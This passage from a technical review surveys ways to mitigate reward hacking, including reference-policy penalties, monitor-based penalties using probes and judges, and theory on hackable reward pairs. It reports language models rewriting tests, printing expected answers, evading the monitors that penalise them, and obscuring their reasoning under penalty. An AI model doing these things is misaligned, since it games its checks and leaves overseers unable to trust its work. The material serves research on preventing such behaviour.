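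A tighter penalty can also limit legitimate improvement. *ODIN* (2024) studied chatbots that earned reward by writing longer answers. A larger KL weight prevented excessive length, but it kept the policy near its starting point and worsened its win score, a measure of answer quality.

### Reward hacking as doing worse than the reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the reference policy to define reward hacking as well as to prevent it. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

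Requiring a correlation excludes reward functions that never had anything to do with the objective. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward would behave terribly, but nobody could reasonably call that reward a proxy. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) described the reference policy as behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward. In the motorway simulation mentioned earlier, high average speed goes with short journeys as long as people drive normally. Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so the correlation is no evidence about what happens when cars do park there.

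Under this definition, whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of reference. The boat in the lagoon is reward hacking if the reference is a competent human racer, but not if the reference steers at random and never finishes a race, because the boat then does no worse than the reference on the true objective. The definition of a hackable pair doesn't depend on a reference in this way.

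### A lower bound on the true reward

The penalty that follows from this definition compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted and the shares adding up to 1. The policy's average reward is Σ μ_π(s, a)R(s, a), which equals the return from the first section multiplied by 1 − γ.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between two occupancy measures by the chi-squared divergence:

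χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

If a policy spends all its time on things the reference policy does a fifth of the time, in the same relative proportions, it does each of them 5 times as often and χ² is 4. If the reference does those things a tenth of the time, χ² is 9.

The proof starts by putting both rewards on the same scale. From each reward, subtract its average under the reference and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Under the reference, both now average 0 and have a variance of 1, and their product averages r. Let e = P − rT, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference, e averages 0 and its variance is

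1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

Because e averages 0 under the reference, its average under the new policy is

Σ μ_π e = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref) e = Σ [√μ_ref · e] · [(μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. Here the first sum of squares is 1 − r² and the second is χ². Writing ΔP and ΔT for the new policy's gains over the reference, in standard deviations, we get

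ΔP − rΔT ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²)

and therefore

ΔT ≥ (1/r)[ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

This matches the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, because calculating χ² would otherwise require dividing by zero.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the square-root term is 1.6, so the true reward must rise by at least (2 − 1.6)/0.6, or about 0.67 standard deviations. At χ² = 9, the term is 2.4, so the bound is about −0.67 and does not guarantee any improvement. The first case is the most favourable possible at χ² = 4, because the proxy gain ΔP can never exceed √χ², which is 2.

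The table gives numbers for an invented task that shows what the divergence can and cannot detect. The rewards are already on the common scale.

| Kind of action | Share of the reference's time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Skilful | 10% | 2 | 2.99 |
| Exploit | 10% | 2 | −0.59 |

A policy that divides its time equally between skilful actions and exploits has a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4. Its true gain is 1.2, well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.67. A policy that uses only exploits and one that uses only skilful actions both have the same proxy gain of 2, but a χ² of 9. The first loses 0.59 in true reward, while the second gains 2.99. The bound is the same for both because it depends only on the proxy gain, the correlation and the divergence.

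The same algebra gives a sharper bound:

ΔT ≥ rΔP − √((1 − r²)(χ² − ΔP²))

In this task it gives 1.2 for the mixed policy and −0.59 for the policy that only exploits, and both values match the policies' exact results. It rises above zero at the same point as the original bound, so it changes the size of the guaranteed improvement but not when improvement is guaranteed.

To train an agent, the designer maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ². The theorem gives the penalty weight as

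λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. In the example λ is 0.8. The mixed policy scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, the other two score 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the reference scores 0. Without the penalty all three would score 2, and the agent could just as well settle on the exploit.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The usual KL penalty compares the policies' actions in each state, but a small difference in actions can have a large effect over many steps. In an example simplified from the proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent starts in a safe state and can move to a harmful one, from which it can't return. The reference policy makes that move with probability 0.01 at each step, and the trained policy with probability 0.02. The KL divergence between their actions in the safe state is only about 0.004. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99,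 the share of discounted time spent in the harmful state rises from about half to two thirds.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on differences in actions, there is a task where some policy beats the reference on the penalised proxy but does worse on the true reward. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in occupancy measures discourages that drift directly.

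They also prefer the chi-squared (χ²) divergence to KL because it grows much faster for unusual behaviour. If the agent does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that behaviour contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average that defines KL, and 999 to the average that defines χ².

For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two ways of comparing policies coincide. The chatbot doesn't choose the prompt, so its occupancy measure depends only on its answers. The two can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps, because its earlier actions influence what it encounters later.

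Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the ratio ρ = μ_π/μ_ref. Each step then earns

r′ = r − (λ/√χ²)(ρ − 1)

The mixed policy in the example takes each of its actions 5 times as often as the reference does, so it loses (0.8/2) × 4 = 1.6 per step, the same amount as before.

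### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the tomato grid, the motorway, pandemic and insulin simulations described earlier, and on RLHF, where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
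|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference. Either penalty prevented most of that damage. Penalising occupancy has the clearest advantage on the insulin task, where penalising actions produced no improvement over the reference. For RLHF, the two penalised rows differ only in the choice of divergence, and the gap between their results is small.

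As in the 2018 tests of impact penalties, the researchers chose each penalty weight by the true reward it produced, which a designer normally can't measure. However, the occupancy and chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, which makes a poor choice less damaging. The row for training on the true reward is not a strict upper limit, since the penalised agent scored higher on the tomato grid.

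### Keeping the task in place and leaving the answer free

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) applies the KL penalty only to the prompt, not to the answer. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text even while it reads the prompt, and training penalises the model if those probabilities differ from the reference model's.

On three tasks, the method kept the rate of reward hacking under 3 percent, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 percent. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved. The researchers suggest that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task. In support of this, they found that copying internal activity on the prompt from one model to another could transfer hacking or reduce it. Altering this activity on the prompt also gave a better balance of hacking and accuracy than altering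 it on the answer.

This approach could avoid much of the usual conflict between safety and improvement, because the model can still write answers that the reference would not. For the same reason, the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues does not cover it. A model could in principle keep its predictions on the prompt unchanged and still hack in every answer. The evidence that this doesn't happen in practice comes from three tasks.

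### Discounting rewards that nobody is sure of

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does without a reference policy and makes the agent distrust uncertain rewards. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from several judges. It scores an action by

Q̄ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Q̄ is the average estimate, σ_m measures the disagreement among the estimates, σ_h measures the disagreement among the judges, and α and β weight the two. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 8 with a total disagreement of 3 scores 2. An action worth 5 with a total disagreement of 0.5 scores 3.3, so the agent prefers it. The formula only works as intended for positive values. An action worth −8 with a total disagreement of 3 would score −2, so uncertainty would raise a bad action's score.

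On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that offered attractive proxy rewards, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6 percent compared with a standard learning algorithm. The agent may not have learned the task, however. On a smaller grid its true return was −4.0, against −19.8 for an ordinary agent. Each step on that grid costs 0.1 and an episode lasts up to 40 steps, so an agent could score −4.0 by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between this agent's observed and true returns, but the returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

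Singha simulated the judges and made one of them much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, which built part of the warning into the test. Discounting only by disagreement among the agent's own estimates still reduced trap visits on the smaller grid from 16.2 to 4. But neither kind of disagreement would reveal a hack that gets a high score from every judge and in every estimate.

### What the reference policy costs

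The guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues is relative to the reference policy, so it ensures little if the reference is poor. If the reference is nearly optimal and the bound is not negative, the trained policy will be nearly optimal too. But if the reference waters only three of nine tomato plants, a small guaranteed improvement still leaves most of them dry. Preference-Based Reward Repair can use a poor reference more easily, because it only compares the agent's attempts with the reference's and doesn't penalise the agent for departing from the reference.

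The experiments suggest how much improvement a penalty can prevent. The agent trained with the occupancy penalty achieved about 86 percent of the improvement over the reference policy that came from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. The penalty may not be the only reason for the pandemic result, because the proxy there also omits the political cost of restrictions.

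The penalty also applies to good new behaviour. In the invented task, it gave the purely skilful policy the same score as the purely exploitative one. It excludes any behaviour that the reference policy never shows, even if that behaviour would improve both the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks where the reference policy already takes all the actions needed for such an improvement, but no policy has a positive bound.

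Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy allows more change. In the exact solution given earlier, each replacement multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/λ), so k stages have the same final effect as one stage with a weight of λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless found that resetting the reference gave significantly higher true reward than a single stage, at roughly similar levels of proxy reward. Its explanation is that the route training takes matters as well as the final solution. A reset is still risky if the policy has begun to hack, because that policy would become the new standard of acceptable behaviour.

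The designer must also know the correlation, or assume one. Suppose the proxy gain is 1.8 and χ² is 4. A correlation of 0.6 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33, but if the real correlation is 0.4, the true reward could fall. For a learned proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error of at most 40 percent of the true reward's variance, measured on the reference's behaviour, implies a correlation of at least 0.6. To measure that error, someone has to judge the true reward for a sample of the reference's behaviour. This is easier than judging everything an agent might discover in training, but it is impossible if the judges can't recognise good behaviour.

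## Penalising hacks that a monitor detects in language-model training

When a language model writes code, a hack often leaves traces, such as an altered test or an answer copied from an example. A designer can use a monitor to look for these traces in every attempt and subtract its score from the reward. In the simplest set-up, the model writes a program, and visible tests give a reward R of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The monitor gives a score ψ, from 0 for no sign of a hack to 1 for a clear one. Training then uses

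r′ = R − λψ

The score ψ plays the same role as the cost signal in the cleaning gridworld, but because it is an estimate, it misses some hacks and penalises some legitimate outputs. Most such experiments fix λ in advance instead of adjusting it to keep ψ within a limit.

The monitor is usually a judge or a probe. A judge is a second language model that reads the attempt by the model being trained and rates it. A probe is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. These are already computed when the model generates text, so a probe adds little running time.

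### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of these experiments train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r′ − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

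Suppose a group of eight contains one honest success, five honest failures and two hacks that pass the tests. The monitor scores both hacks 1 and everything else 0.

| Attempt | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 2 | Advantage at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | +2.12 | 1 | +1.88 |
| Each detected hack | 0.5 | +0.71 | −1 | −1.46 |
| Each honest failure | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.21 |

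At λ = 0.5, a detected hack earns a reward of 0.5 and an honest failure earns 0, so training makes the hack more likely even though the monitor caught it. On a problem that the model never solves honestly, this penalty would have no effect, because the group would contain only rewards of 0.5 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

If all eight attempts are hacks with the same monitor score, they all earn 1 − λ. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, however large λ is. The penalty therefore has to take effect while some attempts are still not hacks.

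### How large the weight must be

The necessary weight depends on the monitor's errors and on how often honest work succeeds. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, that every hack passes the tests, and that an honest attempt passes with probability p. The average rewards are

hack: 1 − 0.9λ

honest attempt: p − 0.05λ

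Honest work earns more on average if

λ > (1 − p)/0.85

The penalty weight λ must exceed about 0.94 if honest success is 20 percent likely, about 0.35 if it is 70 percent likely, and about 1.18 if no honest program can pass the problem. A weaker monitor requires a larger weight. If the monitor catches only 60 percent of hacks, the threshold when honest success is 20 percent likely rises to about 1.45.

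Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, make a similar calculation for a coding task that gives 3 points for a correct program and 0.5 for one that compiles. An attempt flagged as a hack loses 3 points, and the monitor correctly classifies 90 percent of both hacks and honest attempts. A hack is worth 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time is worth 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. If the monitor were right only 70 percent of the time, the same arithmetic would give 1.4 for the hack and 0.65 for the honest attempt, so hacking would earn more reward.

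### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Wong and colleagues built three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to hack without being prompted to. In the first, the model solves programming problems and can replace the function that runs the tests. In the second, it answers patients' questions. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns 1 point, and one that agrees with the patient's mistaken guess earns 0.5. In the third, it writes short biographies for a reward that gives too much weight to detail, so it invents facts. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

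On the programming problems, the model learned to hack in every run without a monitor. With a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, it still hacked in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a judge.

A penalty half as large did not reduce hacking at all, probably because a detected hack would still earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Larger penalty weights and more sensitive monitors suppressed more hacking, but they could damage training. When the researchers doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

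The alternative to a penalty is *screening*, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. They don't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation, and they get no advantage value. Screening avoids making a detected hack more likely but, unlike a penalty, doesn't make it less likely.

Penalties and screening have different effects when the monitor misses a hack. Suppose that a group of eight attempts contains six honest failures and two similar hacks, of which the monitor catches one. With a penalty at λ = 2, the rewards are −1 for the detected hack, 1 for the missed one and 0 for the rest. The hacks' advantages are −2 and +2, so their effects roughly cancel. Screening removes the detected hack, leaving seven attempts. The missed hack then has an advantage of about +2.45, with no negative advantage from a similar hack to offset it.

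Screening tolerates false alarms better than a penalty does, because an honest attempt that the monitor flags is wasted but not discouraged. In the medical environment, the researchers set a probe to catch 75 percent of hacks. At that setting, it also flagged 48 percent of honest answers on a separate test set. Screening with this probe, combined with easier questions, reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The rate of correct answers fell by only 1.2 points. A penalty using a more capable and more sensitive judge, also with easier questions, reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of correct answers.

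The probe worked less well on the biographies, catching only about 30 percent of hacks as they emerged during training. Even the improved probe reduced hacking by just 9 points, compared with 86.2 points for the improved judge. The performance score in this environment is a poor guide because it adds up detail, correctness and writing quality. The model trained without a monitor scored higher than the one trained with the improved judge (1.46 against 1.25), although only 11 percent of its facts were correct, compared with 32 percent.

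In both environments, the researchers set the monitor's sensitivity using labelled examples of the hack, which a designer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't have. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of the work, reported that the best remedies matched training without the loophole and brought no significant increase in hacking, but the later paper concludes that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

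### A weak penalty and a strong one

The clearest evidence about weight comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, labelled the hacks with a judge and some simple rules, and then trained probes on the model's internal activity.

Their labels count an attempted hack even if it fails. This matters because a failed hack already earns R = 0, the same as an honest failure, and only the monitor can lower its reward further. On problems where the model could edit the tests, they compared probes and other classifiers trained on all attempted hacks with ones trained only on successful hacks. They measured how well each detected attempted hacks using AUC, the chance that a random attempted hack scores higher than a random honest attempt at the same problem. Classifiers trained on all attempted hacks had AUCs between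 0.95 and 1.00, while those trained only on successful hacks had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier usually rated attempted hacks as less likely to be hacks than honest attempts.

For reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues gave the model tests that it could read but not change, so the main hack was to print the expected answers. Some training problems also had a version with an incorrect test that no honest solution could pass. Jiang and colleagues compared their probe with a self-report probe. The self-report probe runs the model again on its finished program, adds a question about whether it responded truthfully, and reads the model's internal activity at a fixed answer of "Yes". The table gives results on new problems during 120 training steps. GPT-5.4 judged which passing programs had cheated.

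| Penalty weight λ | Cheating share of passes, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Cheating share of passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

The scores explain why low weights did badly on problems with incorrect tests. At λ = 0.5, HackTrace gave successful hacks an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so a hack still earned a reward of 0.56 and a failure earned −0.08. Even at λ = 1, the rewards were 0.11 and −0.05. Given the scores at λ = 1, λ would have to exceed about 1.19 for a hack to earn less than a failure. The researchers don't explain why HackTrace did worse than the self-report probe at λ = 0.5, and the arithmetic doesn't either, since HackTrace penalised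 successful hacks more heavily.

With longer training, HackTrace did better than the self-report probe at λ = 1. The figure of 29.8 percent is an average over the whole run, and the cheating share had fallen to 7 percent by step 120. When the researchers continued six pairs of runs, the HackTrace models had no detected cheating between steps 260 and 360, and 21.3 percent of their attempts were honest passes. With the self-report probe, 50.9 percent of passes were still cheating. At λ = 0.5, HackTrace still did worse than the probe.

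At λ = 10, cheating stayed near zero in long runs, but a large weight also magnifies small errors about honest work. On problems with correct tests, the self-report probe gave a score of 0.5 or more to only 2.9 percent of honest passing programs late in the first 120 steps. But its average score for these programs was about 0.2, so the average penalty after weighting was 1.99, while the reward for passing the tests was 1. By step 360, 90 percent of submissions were empty and 2.2 percent were honest passes, compared with 21 percent and 21.8 percent under HackTrace. The model had apparently learned that submitting nothing was safer than submitting honest code.

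The quality of the labels probably mattered more than the type of probe. Jiang and colleagues had trained both probes on an early set of labels that missed many failed hacks. When they retrained the self-report probe on the complete labels, the collapse did not occur. Over steps 260 to 360, the run with this probe had 0.5 percent cheating and 26.2 percent honest passes, compared with 0.8 and 19.9 percent for a run with HackTrace trained on the complete labels. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

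These figures describe a model under unusual pressure to cheat. It was told that any program that passed would count as a success, even one that recognised the examples and printed their answers. Without that sentence, hacking was rare before training. An "honest pass" also doesn't require a program to pass the hidden tests. Under strong penalties, only 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed those tests, up from 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

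### Scaling down the reward for a hack

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a monitor without using any examples of hacked code. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing someone gaming a measure and the other describing someone pursuing its purpose. They took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of sentence as a direction, and the monitor scores each attempt by its position along that direction. The score separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97.

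Their method, Advantage Modification, first converts each attempt's score into z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Attempts at or below average keep their full reward. For the rest, Wu and Tang tried two penalties:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r(1 − α·sigmoid(z))

The sigmoid function converts z into a number between 0 and 1, and α is the penalty weight. The program must apply the penalty before it calculates advantages, so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect the reduced rewards. The paper describes the monitor as reading the last token of the prompt, but all attempts in a group share the same prompt and would therefore get the same score. Anyone who copies the method presumably needs the monitor to read the attempt itself.

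The method was tested on programming problems whose tests the model could rewrite. The hack rates in the table were measured on new problems, where the model could still rewrite the tests.

| Training | Hack rate, Phi-4-mini | Hack rate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% |

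The multiplicative penalty also cut the hack rates of two Qwen3 models from above 75 percent to below 20 percent. Phi-4-mini's rate of correct solutions, measured without access to the tests, rose from 1.2 percent to 12.0 percent, close to the 15.2 percent it reached when it was also trained without that access.

Wu and Tang think the multiplicative form works better because it subtracts the most from high-reward attempts, which drive hacking. But the two forms are not equally strong at the same α. In this environment, a successful hack earns 3.5 and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. For a hack one standard deviation above average, the additive form at α = 2 leaves 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is still more than the honest failure earns, while the multiplicative form leaves about −1.6. At α = 1, the multiplicative form would leave about 0.9, again more than the honest failure, and Phi-4-mini's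 measured hack rate at that setting was 84.0 percent. This is the same lesson as HackTrace at low λ. Wu and Tang's explanation also has some support, because the additive form reduced accuracy when they raised α to 5.

Because z compares each attempt with its own group, some attempts are above average and are penalised even if none of them hacks. This did little harm in training without access to the tests, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2 percent without it. If every attempt hacks, those at or below the average escape the penalty. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying the model write access to the tests is generally simpler than using these penalties, but they left the tests open to study hacking under controlled conditions.

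### Easier problems

A designer can also reduce the incentive to hack by making honest success more likely. In the formula above, raising p lowers the weight the penalty needs. Wong and colleagues compared training sets of equal size on which the model's success rate before training was 20, 38 or 49 percent. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set hacked, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long on the easiest set made little difference to the final hacking rate. Easier problems also reduced hacking when the researchers used a probe or a judge.

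Wu and Tang's models first tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed, then turned to solving the problems, and returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking. To isolate the effect of honest reward more directly, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking, even though the problems were the same.

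The early failures also suggest that a monitor that recognises unsuccessful hacks could penalise attempts to rewrite the tests before the model finds one that works.

### Keeping the monitor reliable

In some of these experiments, policies came to evade the monitor that was penalising them.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works as a penalty. Wong and colleagues tested two monitors that were about equally accurate on a fixed set of programs, Qwen3 235B at 86 percent and GLM 5.1 at 85 percent. The model solved 12.7 percent of problems after training with Qwen3 as the monitor and 19.4 percent after training with GLM. The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70 or 90 percent accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

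One response is screening, which gives the model less information about the monitor. Screening prevented the loss of accuracy that penalties had caused with probes, but it brought no benefit with judges. Even with probes, the model in some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

Training the monitor on hacks from the same environment can help more. Wong and colleagues let three runs hack freely, trained a probe on the results, and then repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty, and none of the repeated runs hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but it became less reliable during training. The choice of training data may help reconcile these results with HackTrace, whose probes mostly stayed accurate during training. Jiang and colleagues trained those probes on programs from the same model and a similar task, while the first probes that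 Wong and colleagues tried had learned from general examples of deception. A strong KL penalty is a less likely explanation, because HackTrace held cheating to 2.8 percent of passes even with that penalty a thousand times weaker.

Designers can also keep a *held-out monitor*, which checks the model but never affects its reward. It is less useful the more it has in common with the monitor used in training. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges never used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. All four judges read the same text with the same instructions. Jiang and colleagues got a better result with two monitors that used different evidence. They penalised hacks with a classifier based on word frequencies, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing attempts, but the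 HackTrace probe, which had played no part in that training, flagged 96 percent of the cheating. A held-out monitor loses its independence if designers repeatedly discard the runs it flags, because they are then selecting models whose hacks it misses.

Designers may want to avoid using the model's written reasoning as a training signal at all. The reasoning can reveal a plan to hack that the finished program does not show. But Wong and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who found that penalties based on this reasoning can make it less informative without stopping the hacking. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward gives up a useful training signal but preserves a way to check the result of training. The experiments by Wong and colleagues can't show how often this is worthwhile, because their models wrote no reasoning before answering.

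A fixed monitor may also miss hacks that appear later in training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, periodically have a language model read recent attempts and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every attempt. They tested the method on clinical counselling and creative writing, where a reward model supplies the proxy. Without the penalties, the proxy score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually declined. The penalties allowed training to continue for longer and improved the final results. The method still improved results after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits the language model had found. However, it depends on a language model that can recognise bad habits when the reward model cannot.

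### What laboratories report

Developers of leading models have published examples of reward hacking from their own training. Wong and colleagues cite OpenAI's accounts of a model that flattered its users and of a model's fascination with goblins, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. They also cite an Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which found that models that learn to hack can become misaligned more broadly. If so, a penalty that eventually stops the hacking may come too late to prevent the broader misalignment.

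Wong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both adapted a probe design for commercial models from *Building production-ready probes for Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026). Wu and Tang describe language-model judges as a common way to monitor models in production. But using a monitor to find hacks differs from training against its score. The penalty experiments here also used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may hack in more sophisticated ways and may be harder to train probes for.

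Once a hack has spread, designers can also roll back the training run, as Anthropic did in the example mentioned earlier. If nearly every attempt in a group involves the hack, GRPO has few honest attempts to favour, and raising λ does not create more. Returning to an earlier version of the model can restore honest attempts, provided the designers also correct the reward before training resumes.

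## What can be proved about a penalised reward

Experiments show how particular agents respond to a penalty. A proof could also cover agents that nobody has trained yet, if it showed that raising the penalised reward never lowers the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states the condition that such a proof would have to meet. Two reward functions form a *hackable pair* if there are policies π and π′ with

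J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If J₁ comes from the proxy and J₂ from the true reward, changing from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no two policies are reversed in this way, the pair is *unhackable*. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

Some unhackable pairs are of no use to a designer. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so the agent has no incentive to choose a worse policy or a better one. *Equivalent* rewards rank all policies in the same order, so a designer with an equivalent proxy effectively already has the true objective. A useful proxy would be simpler than the true reward and still safe to maximise.

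The paper illustrates this with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms and can give up only the kitchen, so it is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that simply counts rooms scores the first two above the third, although together they are worth half a point less.

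### A penalty that works for three policies

A penalty can make a hackable proxy unhackable. In this invented example, the agent has three policies, and training subtracts λ times the penalty from the proxy.

| Policy | Proxy | True | Cost | Penalised proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Known hack | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 − 2λ |

Without a penalty, the hack scores 4 and honest work scores 3, while their true returns are 0 and 3. The penalty lowers the hack's score to 4 − 2λ, so the proxy no longer ranks the hack above honest work once λ ≥ 0.5. The hack and idling have the same true return, so their order doesn't matter. At λ = 0.5 the true reward and the penalised proxy are an unhackable pair, but honest work and the hack tie at 3, so the agent has no reason to choose honest work. A slightly larger λ breaks the tie in favour of honest work.

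If the agent also has a hack that the cost signal doesn't count, with a proxy return of 3.5, a true return of −1 and a cost of 0, then no penalty weight λ makes the pair unhackable, because this hack always scores 0.5 more than honest work. The penalty can also make the outcome worse. Without it, the agent picks the known hack and the true return is 0. Once λ exceeds 0.25, the uncounted hack has the highest penalised return, and the true return falls to −1.

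### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The three-policy result depends on the agent always following a single policy. Suppose instead that it chooses among the three at random, with probabilities that training can adjust. At λ = 1, the hack has a penalised return of 2 and a true return of 0. Working honestly in half of the episodes and idling in the rest gives 1.5 on both measures. The hack therefore ranks above this mixture on the penalised proxy but below it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable again.

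A larger weight penalises the hack too heavily. At λ = 3 the hack has a penalised return of −2. An agent that splits its episodes equally between honest work and the hack has a penalised return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. An agent that works honestly a third of the time and otherwise idles has a return of 1 on both measures, so the penalised proxy again ranks the two agents in the wrong order. Only λ = 2, where the penalised proxy equals the true reward, avoids every such reversal.

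*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable pair of reward functions is always trivial or equivalent over the set of all stochastic policies.

The reason is that return is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure. It is therefore linear in that measure, and each reward function has one fixed direction in which a change of occupancy raises its return fastest. Let u be that direction for the proxy and v the direction for the true reward, both of length 1. If the agent's occupancy moves along u − v, the two returns change at the rates

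proxy: u·(u − v) = 1 − u·v

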